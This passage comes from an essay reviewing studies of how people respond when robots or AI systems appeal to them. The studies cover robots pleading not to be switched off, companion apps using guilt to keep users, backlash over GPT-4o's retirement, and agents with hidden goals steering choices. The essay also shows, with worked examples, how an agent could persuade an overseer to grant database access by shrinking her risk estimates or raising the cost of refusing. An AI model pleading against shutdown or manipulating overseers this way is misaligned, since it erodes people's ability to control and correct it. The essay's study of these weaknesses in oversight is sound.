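Some early evidence comes from simple robots. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and playing a question game. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then told about half of them that it was scared and asked them not to switch it off.

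Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear the plea. Those who heard the plea and still switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average to do so, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who did not hear it. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Some gave reasons unrelated to sympathy, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of doing something wrong.

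Making the robot friendlier made no reliable difference to how many participants left it on after it pleaded. Half of them met a version that joked and talked about itself, and the rest met one that kept to the task. People hesitated longest when the task-focused version suddenly protested (14.4 seconds, against 6.2 for the friendly one), so part of the delay may have been puzzlement.

Leaving the robot on broke no rule in that experiment. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, put 106 students closer to an overseer's position by telling them in advance to switch Nao off after a task. As each student was about to do so, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five students (33%) did not go ahead, including some who told the experimenter they did not know what to do. Asking someone else may be the right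 response for an overseer, so 33% probably overstates how many gave in. The experiment also lacked a comparison group in which the robot made no plea.

Some of the students had supervised the robot during the task, allowing or forbidding each of its moves. About 28% of them left it on, compared with 34% and 36% in the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The supervisors who switched it off did so faster, and those who left it on took longer to decide. Supervising the robot for a few minutes apparently gave them little protection, though responsibility in a real job might give more.

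Students who reported more tension over the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. This fits the idea that people comply to escape an unpleasant feeling, but the students rated their tension after deciding, so a hard decision may have made them tense.

A robot's pleas can also fail to change what people do. IEEE Spectrum describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in which people played a game with a robot and were then told to switch it off, which would supposedly erase its memory and personality permanently. The robot begged them not to. People hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, but Őrsi and colleagues note that all of them switched it off. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of one of Milgram's experiments with a robot as the victim. The participants felt for the robot, but all of them went on to give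 the maximum shock when the experimenter urged them to continue.

A humanlike body may not matter much. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues) compared how operators behaved when a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot protested against a command, and found no significant difference. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm and then switched it off. When all its motors stopped at once, most students described the arm as if it had died, though it had made no plea. The study did not test whether this reaction would make them reluctant to switch it off again.

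In all these studies, people were meeting a machine for the first time, and the machines could do very little. Nao spoke scripted lines while an experimenter controlled it. A current AI system can adapt its appeal to the person reading it, so these rates may not predict well what an overseer would do now. Participants in the switch-off experiments were also not asked beforehand whether a plea would move them, so there are no predictions to compare with their behavior and no level error can be calculated.

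### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. Five of the apps answered 37% of the farewells with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The sixth, a wellness app, used no such tactics.

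The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages for each group.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea that it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
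| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user has not answered it | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The plea most like the robot's had the smallest effect. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages in any group. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages in all five groups, since some people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Guilt might matter more after months of conversation, but the experiment could not test this.

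The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered one of the five manipulative replies. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. These people still meant to go and had a button in front of them for ending the conversation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an appeal can change what people do without changing what they intend. The delay was only a minute or so, but an overseer who stays to soften her refusal gives the agent another chance to change her mind.

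In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy plea and 74 after the imaginary grab. After the hint, the tactic that had kept people longest, it was 43, which was not measurably different from the neutral farewell, although people did rate the hint as more manipulative. An overseer on guard against begging might not object to an agent that says it has found something she will want to see.

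### Pleasing people instead of pleading with them

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. Participants considered hypothetical scenarios involving either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with the agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

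The neutral agent tried to help. The second agent had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

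The paper is inconsistent about two of the financial figures. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal. The hidden goal added at least 26 percentage points in financial decisions on either set of figures, and about 30 in emotional decisions.

"Emotional" here refers to the type of decision, and the agents did not rely mainly on pity or guilt. Guilt trips made up 5.1% of the third agent's responses about emotional problems and 2.4% of those about purchases. Its most common tactic in both was to make the person feel good. Giving an agent the list of tactics did not raise the rate of harmful choices, which suggests that someone needs little knowledge of psychology to get an AI system to manipulate people.

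In the emotional decisions, 86% of people found the agent with a hidden goal helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral agent, and only 8% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. But these people had no rule to keep and faced no consequences for a bad choice. Their ratings of the options also changed, so many may have come to prefer the harmful option, which is closer to being persuaded than to breaking a rule they still endorsed.

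### Attachment and the retirement of GPT-4o

Attachment can affect a decision even if the AI makes no appeal. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists emotional over-attachment among the risks of humanlike AI, but notes that some users report benefits such as short-term relief from loneliness. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study that found some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality.

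The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold, and the backlash led OpenAI to restore it temporarily for paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Eight months later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), supporters were still campaigning to save it, and one proposed that OpenAI publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

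Attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond in 402 of them (27%). Other users had lost a tool they had built their work around, or resented losing the choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who cried all morning and another who thought the new version reasoned badly. In a much larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about one in ten as concerning users' rights and AI governance. The reversal therefore shows that customers' protests can delay a retirement, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to attachment.

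Users' attachment does not always sway decisions about an AI. Chinese rules against inducing emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and at least two platforms removed their user-made companions that day. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes users who grieved, complained and in some cases sued. A month later, the platforms had not responded publicly. Users were also distressed by model retirements after GPT-4o's. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that they mourned that model too.

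A delay like the one for GPT-4o could be dangerous if a company needed to withdraw an unsafe model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Training a model to please people could be enough to cause this, even if the model had no plan to stay in use.

These studies examined users, many of whom wanted company, and not staff assigned to oversee a model. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarises research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that found most people form no emotional relationship with work-focused tools like ChatGPT, though a minority do. An engineer who supervises a coding agent did not choose it for friendship, but might still grow fond of it after a year of working together. The evidence here does not show how often that happens or whether it would change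 the engineer's decisions.

Other people's attachment to a model may affect a manager who is deciding whether to retire it more than her own does. Even if she feels nothing for the model, she may face thousands of customers who do. Their grief puts social pressure on her, and she risks losing their subscriptions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed five online forums for users of companion apps, found that people's reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was final. She might therefore face less opposition if she could tell customers that the company was keeping the model's weights.

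### Whether the appeal deserves weight

When an agent asks for database access, its feelings, if it has any, do not affect whether the task needs that access. They might matter when the decision is about the AI itself, such as whether to delete it. If an AI system has interests, its plea could be evidence of something the overseer ought to consider.

*Robot Rights?* (2020) argues that a robot isn't wronged merely because it appears to suffer, and compares it to the actor in Milgram's experiments. The volunteers who believed they were hurting him may have done something troubling, but they didn't wrong him, because he was only pretending. The comparison holds if the robot feels nothing, which people who take AI welfare seriously doubt.

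*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI model taking the precautionary view. While writing code for an experiment designed to distress another AI system, Claude added a closing message that explained the experiment to the subject and thanked it. Claude reasoned that this took almost no effort and was decent if there was any chance that the distress "tracks something real". Claude's statement is not evidence that AI systems can suffer, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

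An overseer who is moved by an appeal is not necessarily mistaken, because the feeling can draw her attention to a consideration that her rule left out. Briggs and Scheutz's *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* presents a robot's protests as a way to promote ethical behaviour in the people who command it.

But she can learn little from the plea alone. Researchers wrote the line in which Nao said it was afraid, and the companion apps' pleas benefit companies that earn more when users stay. A system could produce the same words whether or not it had interests. Much also depends on whether she can revisit the decision before it does harm. If she switches a system off, she can keep its weights and let others consider its plea before anyone deletes them. An agent that gets access to live customer data can do harm before anyone has time to reconsider.

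## Whether high stakes make people hold to their resolve

Most people in the studies described so far had little to lose. Students handed over their phones for a few minutes, and readers who followed a chatbot's advice got an e-book they might have enjoyed anyway. An engineer who lets an agent write to a live customer database could lose her job, and her company could lose its customers. She may reasonably say she would take the agent's request more seriously than a student takes a puzzle about billiard balls.

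Her argument could mean that high stakes make her forecast more accurate, because she thinks harder before promising to refuse. It could mean that they make her try harder when the request arrives, for instance by checking whether the failing test needs write access. Or it could mean that they make her refuse as she intended, even when doing so is unpleasant. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, since she could spend an hour examining a request and still approve it.

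### Forecasts about choices with real consequences

Paying people for accurate forecasts raises the stakes of forecasting, but it did not close the gap between predictions and behavior in Sommers and Bohns's search experiments. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found in *Digital Addiction* that smartphone users only partly foresaw their own self-control problems, even though they were paid for accurate predictions.

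Usually, though, only the decision has high stakes, and the forecast is a casual answer to a hypothetical question. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared hypothetical answers with real choices between money and another person's pain. Twenty volunteers, who believed the shocks were real, each received £20 and made 20 decisions. In each decision, they could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent an electric shock to someone they had just met. A random draw then multiplied the money they had left by up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do.

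People who only imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, and just 7% said they would keep anything. Those who faced it kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. When the researchers described the experiment to another 88 people, 74% wrongly expected volunteers to keep less money when the shocks were real. The real choice made the other person's pain more serious, but it also made the volunteer's own gain more serious. Likewise, when the engineer makes a real request, both the danger to customers and the chance of finishing the release tonight are real.

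The size of this gap is uncertain because the groups were small and the written question was close to an all-or-nothing choice, whereas people in the real version could keep a little at a time. In a follow-up, 15 people met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people in the real version. The forecasters therefore seem to have been wrong more because they lacked detail than because they had no real stakes. Forecasters who watched Kawakami's film of a racist remark had plenty of detail but predicted no better, perhaps because they had no decisions to make.

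*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* tested whether a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict how that person behaves. Participants had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it, not knowing that the shock was fake. The paper reports that their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, but did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision. An overseer's stated principles might similarly predict how uneasy she would feel about an improper approval, but not whether she would grant it. The comparison is loose, because people can reasonably disagree about the mice, while an overseer's rule specifies what she should do.

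### More effort, few better answers

The best test of very large rewards comes from Nairobi, where researchers could afford to offer students more than a month's income. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students problems that commonly lead people into error. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Other problems tested whether students ignored relevant statistics, reasoned badly about a logical rule or let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. A correct answer could earn some students 130 shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000.

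Students playing for the larger bonus spent 39% longer on each question. They answered 48% of the bat-and-ball problems correctly, compared with 38% for students playing for the smaller bonus. They did not do reliably better on any of the other five tasks, and error rates with the larger bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%. Confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Students rated their confidence on the bat-and-ball problems at 6.2 on a 0-to-7 scale, though they got most of them wrong.

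Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps when people only have to distrust a tempting answer, but helps much less when they lack the right approach to the problem. Across all the tasks, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of being right. High stakes should help the engineer if a second look at the agent's request would show that the test never touches the customer database, because they make her more likely to take that look. If she doesn't understand the system well enough to spot the flaw, she may spend longer on the request and approve it anyway.

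A group of 45 researchers who study incentives and 23 Harvard students overestimated the effect of the larger bonus, predicting that it would improve performance by about 25% on average. Managers may make the same mistake when they assume that an overseer will catch a bad request because so much depends on it. Very large rewards can even worsen performance, since people sometimes choke under pressure at tasks such as throwing darts or memorising sequences.

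The Nairobi students worked alone on puzzles, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Their results show that high stakes often fail to improve judgment, but don't show whether stakes help people follow a rule they already understand.

### Bad advice from an AI

An overseer who can't tell whether a request is proper should withhold approval, much as someone who doesn't know an answer should say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people admit they don't know in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six questions about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, which was nearly always wrong. In the first two experiments, which offered no bonuses, people without the AI declined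 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people with access to it.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These stakes made people more careful. In one experiment, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was involved, and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. But people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%. Those with the AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, so they lost about six cents a question, when they could have lost nothing by declining every time.

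Money did not correct their confidence either. In an earlier experiment in the series, people with both the AI and the bonus rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average and got 17% of the questions right. Those with the bonus but no AI rated theirs at 38 and got 33% right.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a larger improvement on reasoning problems like the bat-and-ball problem. They paid people 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The table compares the share of questions people answered correctly in this study and in the one by Marcoccia and colleagues.

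| Experiment | Wrong AI, no bonus | Wrong AI, bonus | No AI, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film questions, AI on request | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| The same, with a reminder of the bonus before each question | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| The same, with AI advice always on screen | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| Reasoning problems, bonus and feedback | 31% | 46% | 64% |

The bonus helped in every row, but people with a misleading AI still did much worse than people with the same bonus and no AI. Shaw and Nave cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. An engineer may not learn for months that an approval was a mistake, so she could benefit less than their participants did.

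Deadlines can counteract any benefit from high stakes. When people in Shaw and Nave's study consulted the AI and it was wrong, those given the bonus and feedback rejected its advice and found the right answer 37% of the time. In a separate experiment with a 30-second limit, participants did so 6% of the time. A request to prevent an imminent outage may give an overseer more reason to check but less time to do it.

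All these sums were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger or reputational stakes might have done more. A model of reliance on AI helps explain what larger stakes could achieve. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own, which takes effort. She does best for herself by accepting the AI's answer when

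chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that she is right − effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Suppose an overseer gains 5 points for a right answer, loses 5 for a wrong one, and counts the effort of checking as a loss of 1 point. If she would be right 80% of the time when she checks, she accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, because checking isn't worth the effort. If the reward and penalty are ten times larger, the AI has to be right at least 79% of the time for her to accept its answer without checking. In this model, high stakes nearly eliminate the errors that come from saving effort.

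But they do so only if she knows how reliable the AI is. If she believes an AI is right 90% of the time but it is actually nearly always wrong, she will accept its answer however much is at stake. This may have happened with the film questions, since participants had no particular reason to expect such bad advice.

The purpose of a reward can matter as well as its size. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify blurred images with an AI's help, and the maximum payment was £1.80 under every scheme. A bonus for solving an image without the AI, offered only when the AI was unsure, reduced over-reliance and improved results. When the bonus applied to every image, some people sacrificed accuracy to pursue it.

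### Paying people to disagree with a group

An overseer may approve a request she can see is improper because everyone around her wants her to. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied a simple version of this by asking people which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students in Bern and paid about half of them a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

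Students almost never made a mistake when the actors answered correctly, so most of them could evidently see which line was right. When the actors were wrong, students without the bonus gave the wrong answer 33% of the time and students with it 25%, so the bonus reduced conformity by about a quarter. A franc is a small reward, but students who disagreed with the actors also risked nothing worse than looking odd to five strangers.

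Higher stakes can also increase conformity. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which some of the 90 participants could win $20 for accuracy. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. A likely reason is that people who can't judge for themselves treat the group's answer as information, and they want good information most when more depends on being right. The experiment was small, and other studies have had mixed results. In one, individual rewards eliminated conformity, but the relevant group had only ten participants. In another, online participants chose the most popular answer more often when paid for being right.

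If Baron's result holds, the effect of stakes on the engineer depends on how clearly she can see the problem. A request for access during forbidden hours is like the easy task, so the danger to customers should help her refuse even if her colleagues object. If she can't tell whether the access is necessary and three colleagues say it is, the same danger may make her more likely to trust them.

### How an opponent can cancel high stakes

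Stakes can influence an overseer only through what she believes about them. Suppose she weighs the harm she expects from approving a request against the immediate relief of giving in. She refuses when

probability of harm × loss > relief of yielding

Suppose the relief is worth 5 to the overseer. If she thinks that harm has a probability of 0.2 and would cause a loss of 100, her expected loss from approving is 20, so she refuses. If the possible loss rises to 1,000 but the agent persuades her that the probability is only 0.004, her expected loss is 4, so she approves. If the true probability is still 0.2, the expected loss from her approval is actually 200, ten times what it would have been at the lower stakes.

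High stakes do make the opponent's task harder. When the loss is 100, he has to bring her estimate of the probability below 0.05, and when it is 1,000, below 0.005. If the danger is obvious, he may never get it that low. But few engineers could say whether a particular database change has a one in 100 or a one in 300 chance of going badly wrong, and with a loss of 1,000 she would refuse at the first and give in at the second. The agent might lower her estimate by saying that it has tested the change on a copy of the data, and reduce the loss she expects by adding that a backup exists. Neither argument requires her to care any less about her customers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can already change opinions more effectively than expert human persuaders.

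An opponent can also attach high stakes to refusing. Suppose the overseer puts the probability of harm at 0.02 and the loss at 1,000, so the expected loss from approving is again 20 and she would refuse. The agent then tells her that without access there is a 3% chance of an outage with a loss of 600. Refusing now has an expected loss of 18. Adding the relief of 5 that she would get from yielding makes 23, which is more than 20, so she approves, although she thinks the database is in as much danger as before. Exhaustion could have the same result without any argument if it raised the relief of yielding from 5 to 25.

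An overseer who refuses to weigh consequences is safe from these tactics, and some people may mean that by resolve. This works for a fixed rule, such as no access during working hours, but an exception for emergencies would make her weigh consequences again. If she had agreed in advance to a penalty for any approval of a certain kind, an opponent would at least find that penalty harder to argue away.

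### Certainty tested for money

None of the experiments above asked people to declare that they would hold firm and then had a determined opponent try to change their minds. Some informal games did. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played the part of a confined AI against a gatekeeper who was certain they would not release it. Both gatekeepers let him out, giving up $10 and $20. In three later games for much larger sums, which he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, one gatekeeper gave way and two held firm. If anything, higher stakes may help people hold to their resolve, but five games with self-selected players and private transcripts are very weak evidence.

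People do, therefore, respond to higher stakes. Larger rewards made them work longer or rely less on bad advice, and sometimes improved their answers by several percentage points or more. But larger rewards did not reliably correct the errors, and on hard questions they may have made conformity worse. These experiments mainly rewarded correct answers. No study here measured what matters most to an overseer, which is whether the prospect of a serious loss helps people keep a rule they have promised to keep. An organisation can expect the engineer to read a request for the customer database more carefully than a routine one. But if she adds that the database is too important for her to give in, the organisation has little reason to raise its estimate of her chance of refusing to the 99% she claims.

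## Whether committing in advance closes the gap

An engineer who doubts that high stakes will keep her firm can try to fix her choice in advance, which is called precommitment. Precommitment is soft if it is only a vow or a plan, and hard if it removes the option of giving in or attaches an enforced penalty to it.

The engineer could vow to her team that she will never give an agent write access to the live customer database. She could make an if-then plan, such as "if an agent asks for that access, then I will click 'refuse'". She could agree to lose part of her bonus if she ever grants it. Or she could have a colleague remove her permission to grant it, so that clicking "approve" would do nothing. With only the vow or the plan, she could still approve the request and face nothing worse than discomfort, and perhaps embarrassment if her team found out. The penalty would make approving it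 cost her money, and she couldn't approve it at all without the permission.

### Why a person might need to bind herself

Economists often explain the appeal of such commitments by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put the work off, even though this means working an extra hour.

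In the simplest version of their model, a person counts present costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a number β between 0 and 1. She gives in to a temptation when

immediate benefit > β × later cost

Suppose that approving an improper request would bring an overseer immediate relief of 6 and later harm of 10. If she believes her β is 1, she expects to refuse, because 6 is less than 10. If her β is really 0.5, she yields when the request arrives, because the later harm now counts as only 5. A week earlier, both were in the future, so β shrank them equally, refusing looked better, and she sincerely intended to refuse. The relief becoming immediate is enough to change her choice, whereas in the formula for projection bias a strong feeling changes what a person wants.

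A large enough penalty can stop her from yielding. A delayed penalty must exceed 2, because β shrinks it too (0.5 × 12 = 6). An immediate one need only exceed 1, since that brings the benefit of yielding below 5. Losing some of next year's bonus would therefore deter her less than an equally unpleasant immediate penalty.

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they don't foresee their own present bias and sophisticated if they do. Only sophisticated people want to restrict their later choices. A naive overseer expects to resist pressure without help, so she sees no reason to accept either penalty. The people who most overrate their self-control (restraint bias) may therefore be the least likely to ask for a constraint.

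Self-knowledge can backfire when a person has no way to commit in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward is immediate and the harm comes later, a sophisticated person gives in sooner than a naive one with the same β. She knows that she will yield later, so she gains less by holding out now, and the same reasoning then applies to the moment before. An overseer who expects to approve the agent's tenth request may see little point in refusing the ninth. The result may not carry over to overseers, because the model assumes that the person has to act exactly once, whereas an overseer never has to approve an improper request. It is still a reason to be careful about telling overseers that most people give in and then leaving them without support.

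### The collapse of the deadline study

For more than 20 years, the best-known evidence that commitments improve performance was *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In its two main studies, 99 professionals on a course at MIT had to write three short papers, and 60 other people had to proofread three documents. People reportedly did best when others set them evenly spaced deadlines, and less well when they set their own. In the proofreading study, people with evenly spaced deadlines made 136 corrections on average, while those with a single deadline at the end made 71. This seemed to show that people know they need constraints but choose ones that are too loose.

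That evidence can no longer be relied on, because *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, but deadlines made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. An almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had given the same result. In the version published in July 2026, Hyndman and Bisin call the effect negligible. They could have missed a small benefit, because they chose their sample size to detect differences as large as the original ones and many participants never submitted all three documents.

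Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, had already found that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a long task. As Hyndman and Bisin describe it, participants could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% of those without intermediate deadlines finished, compared with about 40% of those who also had to meet weekly targets.

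Hyndman had received the original data in 2006 from Ariely's MIT email address, and he later passed the files to Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who investigate suspect data on their blog, Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they found that 18 of the 20 proofreaders with a single final deadline exactly matched another proofreader's number of corrections on each of the three documents. Proofreaders who did well on one document were hardly more likely to do well on the next. The correlations ran from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 in the replication. People usually round when they estimate how long a task took. In the replication, 85% of the estimates were round numbers, compared with 12% in the original data, which is about what chance would produce.

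*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, by the same three researchers, describes a different problem with the MIT grades. One simple formula reproduced every final grade except those of 13 of the 49 students who had set their own deadlines. Twelve of the 13 discrepancies supported the claim that spreading out deadlines improves work. Applying the formula to all the students gave a statistical result that appears in a 2001 draft of the paper, so somebody must have changed the grades after the paper was first submitted. A reviewer had asked for the analysis that the changes made successful. Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that someone tampered with the data in both studies, but they don't identify who. To the best of their knowledge, Wertenbroch never had access to the data.

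Both authors accepted the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) wrote that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory, and that he would cooperate with the journal's retraction process. In a later video quoted by Retraction Watch, he said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened. He advised people who had believed in committing to deadlines to "believe it less".

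Wertenbroch called the evidence of tampering convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. He distinguishes between wanting commitments and benefiting from them. Several other studies have found that people will accept limits on their own choices even when those limits have drawbacks, and the replication found the same for deadlines. But the 2002 paper no longer counts as evidence on whether those limits help. An organisation could easily mistake its overseers' willingness to accept a constraint for a sign that the constraint would work.

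Even sound evidence about deadlines would have had limited relevance to overseers, because a deadline is meant to get people to do something they keep putting off, whereas an overseer needs help not to do something.

### If-then plans

A vow states an aim, while an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, also specifies when to act and what to do. The evidence for such plans is extensive and independent of the deadline study. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found average benefits of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations across outcomes that included thoughts, feelings and behaviour. At the bottom of that range, the average person with a plan does better than roughly 61% of people without one, and at the top, about 75%. The smallest benefit is about as large as the shift researchers have produced just by asking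 people to predict what they will do.

Plans worked better when people put them in the if-then form, rehearsed them and were strongly motivated to reach the goal. A determined overseer might therefore gain more from a plan than a half-hearted overseer would, and her resolve would then be somewhat useful even though it predicts little by itself. People can also plan to ignore something. An overseer could prepare for a persistent agent with the plan "if the agent offers a new reason after I have refused, then I will close the request without answering it". That way, she would not have to judge each new argument while tired.

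But she can follow the plan only if she recognises the situation it describes. If the agent asks for a temporary maintenance role and doesn't mention that it includes write access, she may approve it without noticing that her plan applies. An opponent could also persuade her that today's case is different. The average over 642 tests doesn't measure how well a plan works when somebody is trying to get round it, and an organisation should probably expect less than the average.

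### Savings accounts and smoking contracts

Better evidence on hard commitments comes from field experiments in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment with a rural bank that offered 710 clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the restriction, and 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, savings among everyone assigned to receive the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group.

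The account blocked withdrawals but didn't require deposits, and half of the clients who opened one never made a second deposit. Of the 62 who had chosen a target balance, only six reached it within the year. A hard constraint controls only the action it covers. If an engineer can't grant an agent write access but can still run commands on the database, the agent can ask her to run the change herself.

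Another experiment added a financial penalty for failing. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Only 11% of smokers accepted. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months.

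The rise of 3 points is an average over everyone who received the offer. If the offer affected only the smokers who accepted it, their chance of passing rose by about 27 points (3 ÷ 0.11). Only about a third of them passed, but on that assumption most of those successes were due to the contract. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan is president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman advises it on research, which is a reason for some caution.

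Quitting smoking is closer to an overseer's problem than meeting deadlines is, because the smokers had to refrain from something they craved. But nobody was pushing them to smoke, and they could have given up at any time without harming anyone else. An overseer may need to hold out against a skilled opponent, and a single failure could cause harm.

### Commitments that are too weak

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, asked whether people choose commitments strong enough for them. Her experiment, also in the Philippines, covered 913 people in mostly poor neighbourhoods. Half of them were offered an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty they chose themselves for missing deposits, and 27% of this half signed up. By the dates people had set for reaching their goals, about four months later on average, savings across this half were 429 pesos (about $10) higher than in a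 group with no commitment, which had saved 27 pesos on average. An account that only blocked withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested, raised savings by 148 pesos.

Yet 55% of the people who opened the account with a penalty defaulted and had to pay it, typically losing about a day's wage. More than half of them defaulted immediately after opening the account. The large average gain came mainly from the minority who completed their plans.

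Suppose the overseer in the earlier example knows she has a present bias but thinks her β is 0.55 when it is really 0.5. She expects to be tempted, because 6 is more than 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, and calculates that a delayed penalty of 1 will stop her, because 0.55 × 11 is just over 6. When the request comes, the later costs count as only 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, which is less than 6. She approves the request and incurs the penalty, so she is worse off than if she had never agreed to one.

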